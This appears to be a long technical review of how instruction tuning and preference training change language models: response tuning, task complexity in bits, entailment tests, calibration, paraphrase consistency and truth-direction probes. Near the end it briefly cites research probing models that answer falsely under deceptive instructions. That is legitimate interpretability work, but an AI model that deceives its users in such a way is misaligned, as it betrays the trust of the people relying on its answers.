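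A base model can assign a higher probability to a fitting response than to an unrelated one and still rarely give it. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a probability of 97.9% to further requests, 2% to a tiramisu recipe and 0.1% to an itinerary for Paris. If tuning multiplies the weight of anything that looks like a response by 1,000, the recipe rises to 91%, the itinerary rises to 5%, and further requests fall to 4%. The recipe is still 20 times as likely as the itinerary, as it was in the base model, because tuning multiplied the weight of both by the same factor.

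Two simpler explanations failed when tested. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the template with arbitrary letters lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%. Some responses begin by restating the question, which could reveal the missing instruction, but rewriting them to remove the restatement left OLMo's win rate at 43.3%. OLMo's developers also did not deliberately include any instruction data in its pretraining, though web text contains many questions followed by answers.

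An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found the same effect independently. They tuned four newer base models on the responses from three instruction datasets. Human raters accepted 84% of the responses from a model with 2 billion parameters and 90% from one with 9 billion. In direct comparisons with instruction tuning, a GPT-4 judge preferred the response-tuned Llama model about 40% of the time, while human raters called 72% to 82% of the comparisons ties.

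An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. The tuned models then refused harmful requests almost as often as models trained on complete pairs. The refusals explained the policy behind them, which hinted at the missing requests, but the models still had to recognise when a new request fell under that policy.

### Tuning on one narrow task

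Response tuning still shows a model good responses across many topics. Hewitt and colleagues also removed that variety by tuning each model on a single task. They tuned one model only on 571 poems and another only on 1,000 school mathematics problems, yet both usually answered other requests in ordinary prose. The mathematics model often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data, but it used the full mathematical format mainly for requests that resembled mathematics problems.

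Chess was the exception, since nearly every response was another chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the openings were so predictable that the model learned to produce them regardless of the prompt. The chess prompts also contained only the two players' ratings, so they didn't resemble requests.

The poetry model tended to answer requests unrelated to poetry, behaviour that resembled neither the poems nor the base model's usual output. This tendency apparently came from pretraining, and quite different kinds of tuning could bring it out.

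### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues suspected that so many kinds of tuning work because the required change is simple. The token comparison by Lin and colleagues had not shown this, because a change that affects few tokens could still be complex. Similarly, a weak chess engine may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could still take great skill to know which moves to change and how.

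They therefore wrote the change by hand. Their method combines the base model with a small set of rules as a product of experts, meaning that it multiplies the probabilities from both. If the rules give token $w$ a total score of $r(w, x)$ after text $x$, the combined probability is

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w, x)}$$

There are three rules:

1. The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily, reaching 15 after 250 tokens. Halfway there, the rule already multiplies the token's weight by about 1,800. Without it, base models tend to go on and on.
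2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score everywhere. The rule makes "I", "We", "What", "should" and some symbols from the chat template less likely, and makes line breaks, list markers and exclamation marks more likely. A score of −6 cuts the weight of "should" to about a four-hundredth.
3. Every token already used gets a score of −1.5, which reduces its weight to 22%. The published code appears to count the tokens of the instruction as well, which would also discourage the model from repeating the question.

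With these rules, the Llama base model won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, up from 2.4%. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%. Hewitt and colleagues admit that the answers were often mediocre. In one of their examples, the model answered a question about how US states got their names with general facts about the country.

This result is the strongest behavioural support for the distribution argument, because a shift in the distribution alone made a model that almost never followed instructions follow them often. The base model's weights stayed the same, so nothing it had learned can have changed. The rules contain no facts and no information about which answer suits which question. The formula has the same form as the optimum of preference training, with the scores in place of the rewards, but it works on one token at a time instead of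 whole responses.

The experiment shows that such a shift can be enough for basic instruction following. It doesn't show that ordinary tuning works this way, and Hewitt writes in a blog post that tuning on a single task probably doesn't teach a model these rules. The instruction-tuned model still won about three-quarters of the comparisons. A model can also follow instructions without having the right truth conditions, since an answer can suit the request and be false.

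### Gains that continue with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that these studies had mostly evaluated models by whether judges preferred their chat responses. They tuned several Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples and measured performance on tasks such as mathematics, programming and multi-step questions. The scores $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $P \propto D^{1/b}$, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied the score by about the same factor. The gains continued up to the largest datasets, which for mathematics had 7,500 problems.

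They also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, and also presented evidence that tuning can teach a model facts from after its pretraining.

Their most damaging result casts doubt on preferences as a measure. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, following LIMA's own instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%.

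Hewitt and colleagues also relied on a judge model, so their win rates may partly reflect style. An and colleagues did measure accuracy. With one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B solved 51% of school mathematics problems after instruction tuning and 44% after response tuning. The base model solved 56% when its prompt included eight worked solutions, so in this case neither kind of tuning improved the model's mathematics.

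That last figure also bears on the objection by Raghavendra and colleagues, because eight examples in a prompt gave a base model a better score than 1,000 training examples did in their study. The Llama versions and test conditions differed slightly, but a model that improves with more data may be learning to use reliably an ability it already had, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge. The central question of *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) is whether training makes behaviour that was already within reach more probable or adds behaviour that was out of reach. Instruction tuning can do either, depending on the quality of the demonstrations.

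### Is there a neutral core?

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) objects to the stronger view that tuning places a removable filter over a neutral core. He points out that tuning changes the same weights that store a model's knowledge and skills. The core is not neutral either, since pretraining text has its own biases and omissions.

His main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its official app has separate filters that interrupt answers on politically sensitive topics, but the weights also produce refusals. Other groups have removed many of these refusals by further tuning or by editing the weights, and report that the model kept most of its performance on standard tests. Lin concludes that the model's censorship is more than superficial but not permanent.

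His point about shared weights shows where tuning acts, but not how much it changes. If developers can remove the refusals and keep the other abilities, the two must be at least partly separable. Tuning looks less benign in an experiment cited by Lin and colleagues, where training on a large collection of language tasks reduced a Llama model's score on a set of difficult reasoning problems from 36.9 to 2.8. Some of that drop may come from a habit of giving short answers without working through the problem. Whatever the cause, a superficial change in style would not have lowered the score so much unless the model's reasoning depended on its style.

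### Measuring the information in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the hypothesis leaves undefined. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity measured in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the conditional task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

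$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

A program that solved school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program can solve many such tasks if it has access to a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three types of program, which contained either a prompt, training examples with code to tune the model on them, or an adapter (a small set of additional weights). They compressed the prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so a token with probability 1/8 takes three bits. The compressed size of a text is then its pretraining loss in bits. They counted the program's own code toward its length,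 but not the model or standard software libraries.

The programs were very short. With 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model solved 72.2% of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models tested solved more than 30%. A program of 151 kilobytes, almost 300 times as long, raised the score to 78.4%. This result is compatible with the objection by Raghavendra and colleagues, since a little information can provide most of the performance while the last few points take far more.

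Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared pretrained and post-trained versions of two smaller models. They needed programs of about 600 kilobytes to 6 gigabytes to get their best scores from the pretrained versions. After post-training, programs of less than a kilobyte reached the same scores, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. They interpret this as a precise version of the idea that post-training makes it easier to access what a model learned in pretraining.

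The comparison is less clear than it looks, because the short programs use a model that has already been through post-training. By the definition, and ignoring a small constant,

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{pre}}) \leq C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{post}}) + C(\theta_{\text{post}} \mid \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

where the last term is the number of bits it takes to turn the pretrained weights into the post-trained ones. Post-training has moved into the weights what a longer program would otherwise have to supply, and that could include new abilities as well as access to old ones. For both models, the post-training data included training material for the mathematics and instruction-following tests, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. The figure of 6 gigabytes is also about the size of all the smaller model's weights, so it probably reflects the cost of storing a complete tuned model,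 and a much shorter program may exist.

### Little information can change a lot

A short program shows that adapting the model took little information, but much may still have changed inside the model. A program that contains a few training examples and tunes the model on them can change every weight. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' largest mathematics dataset takes about $3 \times 10^7$ bits. Recording how tuning changed each of the 3 billion weights in their smallest model would take $3 \times 10^9$ bits, about a hundred times as many, even at one bit per weight.

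The amount of information doesn't determine whether words change meaning either. A one-line program can swap "hot" and "cold", as in the earlier example, but teaching a model random ten-digit phone numbers for 100,000 people takes about 400 kilobytes of information and need not change what any word means.

The superficial alignment hypothesis could therefore be right that tuning adds little, even if the tuned model processes sentences differently. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) traced worse judgments after post-training to changes that included early-layer weights, although the models' representation of the text remained largely intact.

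## 2024: the entailment test on real models, and what a shifted distribution does to it

The entailment theorems of 2022 describe an ideal language model that has learned from idealised writers. In 2024, Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the test for informative writers to twelve real models, four of them tuned. The models' probabilities carried information about entailment, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

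### The test on ordinary sentences

They gave each pair of sentences a score,

$$\hat{E}(x, y) = \log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$)$$

where $\$$ again marks the end of the text. This is the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios in the theorem for informative writers, so a score of zero should mean that $x$ entails $y$.

Scores from real models are never exactly zero, so Merrill and colleagues ranked the pairs by score. They measured how often a random entailed pair ranked on the predicted side of a random non-entailed pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

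Most of the test pairs came from four crowdsourced collections, which ranged in size from 2,490 pairs (RTE) to 392,702 (MNLI). The researchers also generated five smaller sets, each testing one kind of entailment. In the set on connectives, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia". In the set on numbers, "At least two of the crops failed" entails "At least one of the crops failed", like the earlier example of John's cats.

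The base models were the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, from 117 million to 70 billion parameters. The tuned models were two sizes of Vicuna, a chatbot made by tuning Llama, and two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, whose tuning included preference training.

On the crowd-built collections, the probabilities of the largest Llama 2 base model separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance and a baseline that used only sentence length. Models that predicted web text more accurately also tended to do better on entailment. In checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, performance on three of the collections rose sharply together after about a billion tokens of pretraining. Ordinary pretraining therefore picks up something about entailment, though the separation was far from perfect.

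### The reversed sign

Merrill and colleagues had expected entailed pairs to get the lower scores, because informative writers should seldom state what they have already implied. On all four collections, entailed pairs got the higher scores instead. Contradictory pairs should score low because a sentence that contradicts the previous one is an unlikely continuation, but they can't explain the result, since the pattern remained when the researchers removed them.

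The reversal held for sentences with "all" and "some", for passives such as "Mia was seen", and for sentences that drop an indirect object. Sentences with connectives followed the original direction, and those with numbers mostly did too.

As a check, Merrill and colleagues fitted a regression on labelled pairs to weight the four log probabilities. The fitted weights had the same signs as in the reversed test, but the two terms that involve repeating $y$ had smaller weights. They suspect that networks' tendency to copy text from earlier in the prompt makes them overestimate $p(yy)$.

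The reversal contradicts the intuition behind the theorem more clearly than it contradicts the theorem itself, which requires entailed pairs to score zero but lets other pairs score above or below it. In the cat example with informative writers, the non-entailed pair "at least one" followed by "at least two" scores about −0.7, so the entailed pair scores higher there too, even though every writer obeys the theory.

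### Why people write what they have already implied

Merrill and colleagues tested whether real writers avoid redundancy, using sets of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers. Two classifiers judged whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth, and the researchers checked by hand the cases where both agreed. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in Multi-News, a collection of news articles.

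For comparison, they supposed that a writer could always replace an entailed sentence with one of the same length that conveys 10 nats of new information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An informative writer would then choose the entailed sentence with a probability of at most $e^{-10}$, on the order of $10^{-5}$. The observed rates are about 50 to 400 times as high. The figure of 10 nats is a rough guess, but it would have to be much too high to explain the difference.

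About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier statement, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer complained at length that the oysters were watery and lacked substance, then reported being "fairly disappointed in the oysters".

Merrill and colleagues tried to build each habit into the theory. Writers may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If that caused the reversal, repeating $x$ several times before $y$ should restore the original direction, since the listener would then almost certainly have heard $x$. Instead, the reversed test worked better with the repetitions. Inserting blank spaces helped nearly as much, so the gain probably came from giving the network more steps of computation.

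Their other proposal is that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process. Write $\Delta(x, y)$ for the effort that reading $x$ first saves on $y$. The score then becomes

$$\hat{E}(x, y) = E(x, y) + \Delta(x, y) - \Delta(y, y)$$

where $E(x, y)$ is the score the original theory predicts. If $x$ explains $y$ well, $\Delta(x, y)$ is large, and an entailed pair can get a high score. This predicts that irrelevant sentences in the premise should lower the score, as in "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo. Olivia lives in France." The prediction held for all the models with around 70 billion parameters but not consistently for smaller ones. The account is promising but incomplete, because it doesn't say in advance which kinds of sentence will reverse. The researchers also acknowledge that the models' errors in estimating probabilities could have caused the reversal, whatever people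 write.

None of this compares base models with tuned ones. Merrill and colleagues plotted all twelve models together and gave no separate averages for the four tuned models. They warned that the theory may apply less well to models after RLHF or similar training. One possible reason is that the theorem depends on who the writers are and what they choose to say.

### Three ways to shift a distribution

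The results below describe how particular changes in a corpus would affect the test. They are inferences from Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's theorem for uniformly truthful writers, not experimental findings. They use the same three beliefs, that John has no cats, one cat or two, and the rule that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy) = p(xx)$.

| Corpus | p(two, one) | p(two, two) | p(one, two) | p(one, one) |
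|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all beliefs equally common | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.120 |
| 10% believe in no cats, 10% in one, 80% in two | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.114 |
| Nobody believes in exactly one cat | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Two-cat writers often restate "at least one" | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.120 |

In the second row, most writers now believe in two cats. The first two probabilities rise together, from 1/27 to 0.8/9, so the test still finds that "at least two" entails "at least one". The last two still differ, so it correctly finds no entailment in the other direction. The test works for any change in how common the beliefs are, because the share of writers with a given belief multiplies both sides of the equation. But the evidence can become weaker. In the original corpus, $p(\text{one, two})$ is 31% of $p(\text{one, one})$. After the shift it is 78%, and the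 two could appear equal if a model's probabilities are imprecise.

The third row takes this to the extreme by removing everyone who believes in exactly one cat and leaving the other two beliefs equally common. By the test, "at least one" now entails "at least two", which is false. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that every possible belief is held by some writer. A better test would not help, because every remaining writer who can truthfully use one of the two sentences can also use the other, and is equally likely to. Swapping the sentences throughout the corpus would leave every probability unchanged, so the corpus no longer contains the difference in meaning.

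The fourth row keeps the original beliefs but changes a habit. After writing "at least two", a writer now restates it as "at least one" half the time, repeats "at least two" a quarter of the time, and otherwise stops. Then

$$p(\text{two, one}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{18}, \qquad p(\text{two, two}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{36}$$

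The equation fails and the test misses a real entailment, although both sentences are true in the same situations as before. The information can still be recovered in this case, since someone who knew about the habit could correct for it. On the test for informative writers, the score of the entailed pair rises from 0 to 0.69, while that of the non-entailed pair stays at −1.18. Restating what one has implied therefore breaks the exact theorem but makes the reversed test work better.

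### What instruction data probably change

Instruction data plausibly introduce all three kinds of shift. They contain more programming questions and requests for advice than web text, and fewer football reports, so they change how common different situations are. The theorem implies that this change alone is harmless.

Gaps in the tuning data are a more serious risk, because developers select responses that are correct and appropriate. If every response that mentioned a licensed medicine described a safe one, "the medicine is licensed" would appear to entail "the medicine is safe". But a tuned model has also learned from pretraining text in which some licensed medicines are unsafe. Such a gap should therefore do the most damage where the tuning data dominate the model's predictions, as they do after a chat template.

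Tuning almost certainly changes writing habits. Assistants often restate the question, explain their answer and finish with a summary, and they stop at different points from web authors. Some of these changes would cancel out. If tuning doubled the odds of stopping after every sentence, both $p(x\$)$ and $p(y\$)$ would rise relative to the alternatives, and the score would stay the same. A uniform penalty on repeating a sentence would raise every score by the same amount, which shifts the zero point without changing the ranking.

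Real penalties on repetition are probably less regular. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) measured how strongly 15 models responded to words they had already seen. In one experiment, a word such as "rash" ended several sentences that only weakly suggested it, like "James had to see his doctor about his". By the word's fourth appearance, its probability had risen by a factor of roughly 8 to 60 in base models (2.11 to 4.12 in log probability) but only 2 to 6 in tuned ones (0.61 to 1.85). In another experiment, which asked models to classify words as living or nonliving, repetition made two of the eight tuned models less likely to give the correct answer.

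Ren and Wang interpret this as a shift from automatic to controlled processing, terms from cognitive psychology that may suggest more deliberation than the data show. Whether or not they are right, the difference in probabilities matters for the entailment test because an entailed sentence usually shares words with its premise. A weaker boost for repeated words would lower $p(xy)$ most for entailed pairs, and would also lower $p(yy)$. The experiments used single words, and nobody appears to have measured the net effect on whole sentences.

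### Tuned models asked to sample

The entailment test treats a model's probabilities as estimates of how often texts occur. Tuning no longer trains them to match those frequencies. Instruction tuning fits them to the responses in its data, and preference training shifts them towards responses that earn a high reward.

In July 2026, Jang, Kim and Lee measured one consequence in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to draw from a stated distribution, such as A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and repeated each request 200 times. They computed the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the target distribution and the distribution of answers. A model that always answers "heads" for a fair coin has a distance of 0.5.

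Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 were tested at 7 or 8 billion parameters on five targets, and their base versions were off by about 0.2 on average. None of the base models sampled reliably, but the tuned versions were worse, by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 respectively. The tuned version did better in at least one case, where tuned Llama reproduced the 70/30 split almost perfectly and base Llama was off by 0.15.

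OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy after every stage, shows where the error grew:

| OLMo 2 after | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

More training does not by itself cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 and trained on trillions of further tokens without instructions. Its distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the tuned one. Jang and colleagues also varied how much of the weight change from instruction tuning they added to OLMo 2, keeping the prompt fixed. The distance rose with the amount added, reaching 0.410 at 125%, which rules out the prompt format as the cause. But because each OLMo 2 stage builds on the previous one, the figures don't show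 what preference training or reinforcement learning would do alone.

A model can collapse onto one answer and still have information about the others. In a test where the prompt stated the probabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average distance of 0.52 from them when asked for single draws and 0.03 when asked to write them out. A test with 100 American opinion survey questions is more convincing because the prompts didn't contain the results. Simulating 100 respondents one at a time gave a distance of 0.46 from the real answers, and asking directly for the distribution gave 0.22.

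These experiments are indirect evidence about the entailment test, because following an instruction to be random differs from matching the frequencies of a corpus. They do show that a tuned model can assign an answer a very different probability from the one it would report.

### Confidence after tuning

Calibration is a closer match to the question. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining should produce calibration. Suppose a model assigns its answers a probability of 70% but only 60% are right. Its average loss on a two-way question is about 0.696, and lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind,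 based only on its confidence, would reduce the loss. Pretraining should make such adjustments if the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to answer.

To test this on meanings instead of tokens, they sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped the ones that gave the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many tuned models were not, and were typically overconfident.

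Training on rewards gives no such guarantee. Take questions on which a model can't do better than 70% confidence in answer A, and let each correct answer earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum from the formula for preference training gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.7\, e^{7}}{0.7\, e^{7} + 0.3\, e^{3}} \approx 0.99$$

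The model has learned nothing new about the questions, but its probability for A no longer says how often A is right.

By this reasoning, instruction tuning should harm calibration less than preference training does, because it uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version after DPO. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, whichever instruction dataset developers had used. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration after supervised tuning and suggests that tuning makes the network's internal features less diverse. These findings are compatible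 with the Mistral result, because a loss on instruction data can keep a model calibrated only on inputs like those data, and MMLU questions may be quite different.

The chat template might have caused some of the damage. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran six tuned models on MMLU with and without the template to separate its effect from that of the weights. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and each figure is the mean over the six models.

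| Model and prompt | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 68.1 | 6.2 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8 | 19.3 |
| Tuned, chat template | 72.9 | 22.0 |

Most of the increase came from the weights. The increase varied widely between models, with total error rising from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the larger Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smaller Gemma model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. So a tuned model's probabilities depend on who seems to be speaking, which the theorems don't allow for.

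Tuning can improve calibration by some measures. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the unpredictability of a model's own text with its loss on human text. By that standard, tuning reduced the error in most model families. Llama 3 was an exception, possibly because of a tokenizer problem. Base models can drift into overly random text when they write at length, so concentrating the probabilities could help in long text even if it makes short answers overconfident.

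Tuning may also preserve the order of the probabilities even when it changes their sizes. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf (2024) compared plausible sentences with similar but implausible ones. Tuning generally didn't change how well log probabilities distinguished the two, though it sometimes made them less sensitive to the difference. For both base and tuned models, log probabilities were a better guide to plausibility than asking the model directly. This is encouraging for the reversed entailment test, which needs only a ranking, but less so for the exact theorem, which needs two probabilities to be equal.

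### Consistency across paraphrases

Two sentences that entail each other have the same truth conditions, so a model that represents those conditions should treat the sentences alike. Researchers can check whether it does without interpreting its probabilities as frequencies. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model with ten versions tuned on different instruction datasets. They reasoned that such data express the same request in many ways and might teach a model to ignore the wording.

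They first measured how much more similar the activations were for paraphrases than for unrelated or merely similar sentences. On paraphrased statements of fact, the difference was 0.474 in the base model and between 0.513 and 0.629 in the tuned ones. But on one of the two other datasets, a model tuned on ChatGPT conversations did worse than the base model, and another did no better.

The models' answers also generally became more consistent, but not always by much. Across three wordings of the MMLU instructions, the base model's accuracy varied by 1.6 percentage points and the tuned models' by 0.2 to 1.1. When asked to complete paraphrases of the same fact, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y", the base model gave the same answer 81.9% of the time. The tuned models ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%, and only six of the ten improved by more than 1.4 points, the amount the base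 model's score varied between prompts.

Fierro and colleagues used different prompts for the base and tuned models, so the prompt format may explain some of the difference. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by answering "A" to every question. The base model scored 31.1% on MMLU, little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Later evidence is mixed. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports that the output probabilities of Dolly, a family of instruction-tuned models, shifted more across paraphrases than those of most other models. Overconfidence may account for some of this, because the paper measured the shift by KL divergence, which is larger for a confident model even when the change of answer is the same. A model that switches from 60% for one of two answers to 60% for the other has a divergence of 0.08, while one that switches from 95% to 95%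 has a divergence of 2.65. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) tuned Qwen3 models to rank search results and tested them with ten wordings of the instruction. Whether tuning reduced the variation across wordings depended on model size and the wording used in training.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) introduces a measure of whether a model's judgment of a statement holds up alongside other statements. For example, a model might accept "Oslo is in Norway" without having ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Dies and colleagues used probes to estimate how strongly a model supports a statement, first alone and then after "Given" and another statement the model doesn't reject. The first statement's stability is the fraction of these other statements that leave its support above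 a threshold. Across 12 tuned models and three subjects, they compared statements that a model supported about equally strongly on their own. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable judgments changed more, on average, under repeated challenge in conversation. This suggests that the measure captures a real property of tuned models, but it doesn't show whether tuning made their judgments more stable. Dies and colleagues count a false statement as a belief if the model supports it, so greater stability can also mean that a model's mistakes persist.

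## 2023 to 2026: how models encode truth, and whether tuning alters it

Researchers can't tell from changes in a model's outputs whether tuning altered its representations or only how the model uses them, so they have also studied how its activations differ between true and false statements. Most of this work concerns truth directions, which are directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones.

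### Finding a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such directions in Llama 2 models, using simple statements about cities, numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. They began with activation patching. Their prompt contained two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true.

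Patching changed the answer at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the end of the prompt. The activations at the city's name probably encoded which city it was, and those at the end of the prompt encoded the answer the model was about to give. Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement, where the model could have combined the information in the whole sentence.

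They calculated the direction by subtracting one average from another:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{true}}$ is the mean activation over the true statements and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ is the mean over the false ones. The probe computes $\theta \cdot h$ for a new statement with activations $h$, and classifies the statement as true if the result is high enough. Researchers more often train probes by logistic regression, which can tilt the direction away from truth to reduce interference from another feature. In Marks and Tegmark's tests, the difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression and had more influence on the model's answers.

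The directions were more general in larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by superficial properties, such as whether they contained "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction was the same for both.

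### What a probe can mistake for truth

Marks and Tegmark suggest that models of intermediate size may represent how closely terms are associated, as "Beijing" is with "China". In plain statements about cities, close association coincides with truth, so a probe can't distinguish the two.

Suppose one activation encodes whether a statement is true (1 or −1) and another encodes whether the two places it names are associated (3 or −3). "Paris is in France" is $(1, 3)$ and "Paris is in Japan" is $(-1, -3)$, so a difference-of-means probe trained on these statements has the direction $(2, 6)$. The true statement "Paris is not in Japan" is $(1, -3)$ and scores $2 - 18 = -16$, while the false statement "Paris is not in France" is $(-1, 3)$ and scores $-2 + 18 = 16$. The probe gets every negated statement wrong, although the first activation encodes truth perfectly. Training on plain and negated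 statements together cancels the association and gives the direction $(2, 0)$, which classifies all four statements correctly.

The position of the probe matters too. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) placed probes just before the answer and could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False", under both honest and deceptive instructions. Such a probe may detect the coming answer instead of the truth of the statement.

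### Why predicting text might require a truth direction

Pretraining data does not label statements as true or false, so it is not obvious why a model should separate them. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

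They tested the idea with artificial texts of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, for example "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are random.

How much does it help to know whether the first pair was correct? Let the number of possible attributes $|A|$ be large. A network that ignores the first pair does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spreading the rest evenly. Its average loss on that attribute is

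$$H_2(\rho) + (1 - \rho) \log |A|, \qquad H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log \rho - (1 - \rho) \log (1 - \rho)$$

A network that checks the first pair can assign probability 1 to the correct second attribute in true texts and equal probability to every attribute in false ones. Its loss is $(1-\rho)\log|A|$, so checking reduces the loss by $H_2(\rho)$. The reduction is 0.69 when half the texts are true, 0.50 when 80% are, 0.06 when 99% are, and zero when all are.

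### How the small network detects a false statement

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer and could work out how it made the check. In the simplest version, each subject and attribute has its own slots in the activations. When the network reads a subject $x$, it adds the correct attribute $g(x)$ and subtracts $x$. When it reads an attribute $y$, it adds the subject that $y$ belongs to and subtracts $y$. Together these contribute

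$$\big(a\,v_{g(x)} - b\,v_y\big) + \big(c\,w_{g^{-1}(y)} - d\,w_x\big)$$

where $v$ marks output slots, $w$ marks input slots, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to, and the coefficients $a$ to $d$ are positive. If $y$ is correct, then $g(x)$ is $y$, and the terms cancel in pairs, at least partly. If $y$ is wrong, all four remain, so the vector of activations is longer.

The next operation, layer normalisation, rescales every vector to the same length. If the coefficients are all 1, the vector at $y$ has length $\sqrt{2}$ after a correct pair and $\sqrt{3}$ after a wrong one. A component that was 1 in both cases becomes 0.71 after a correct pair and 0.58 after a wrong one, so a threshold between these values separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without the normalisation, no linear probe could separate the two at this position. The rescaling also sharpens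 the network's prediction of the next attribute after a true pair, which lowers the loss.

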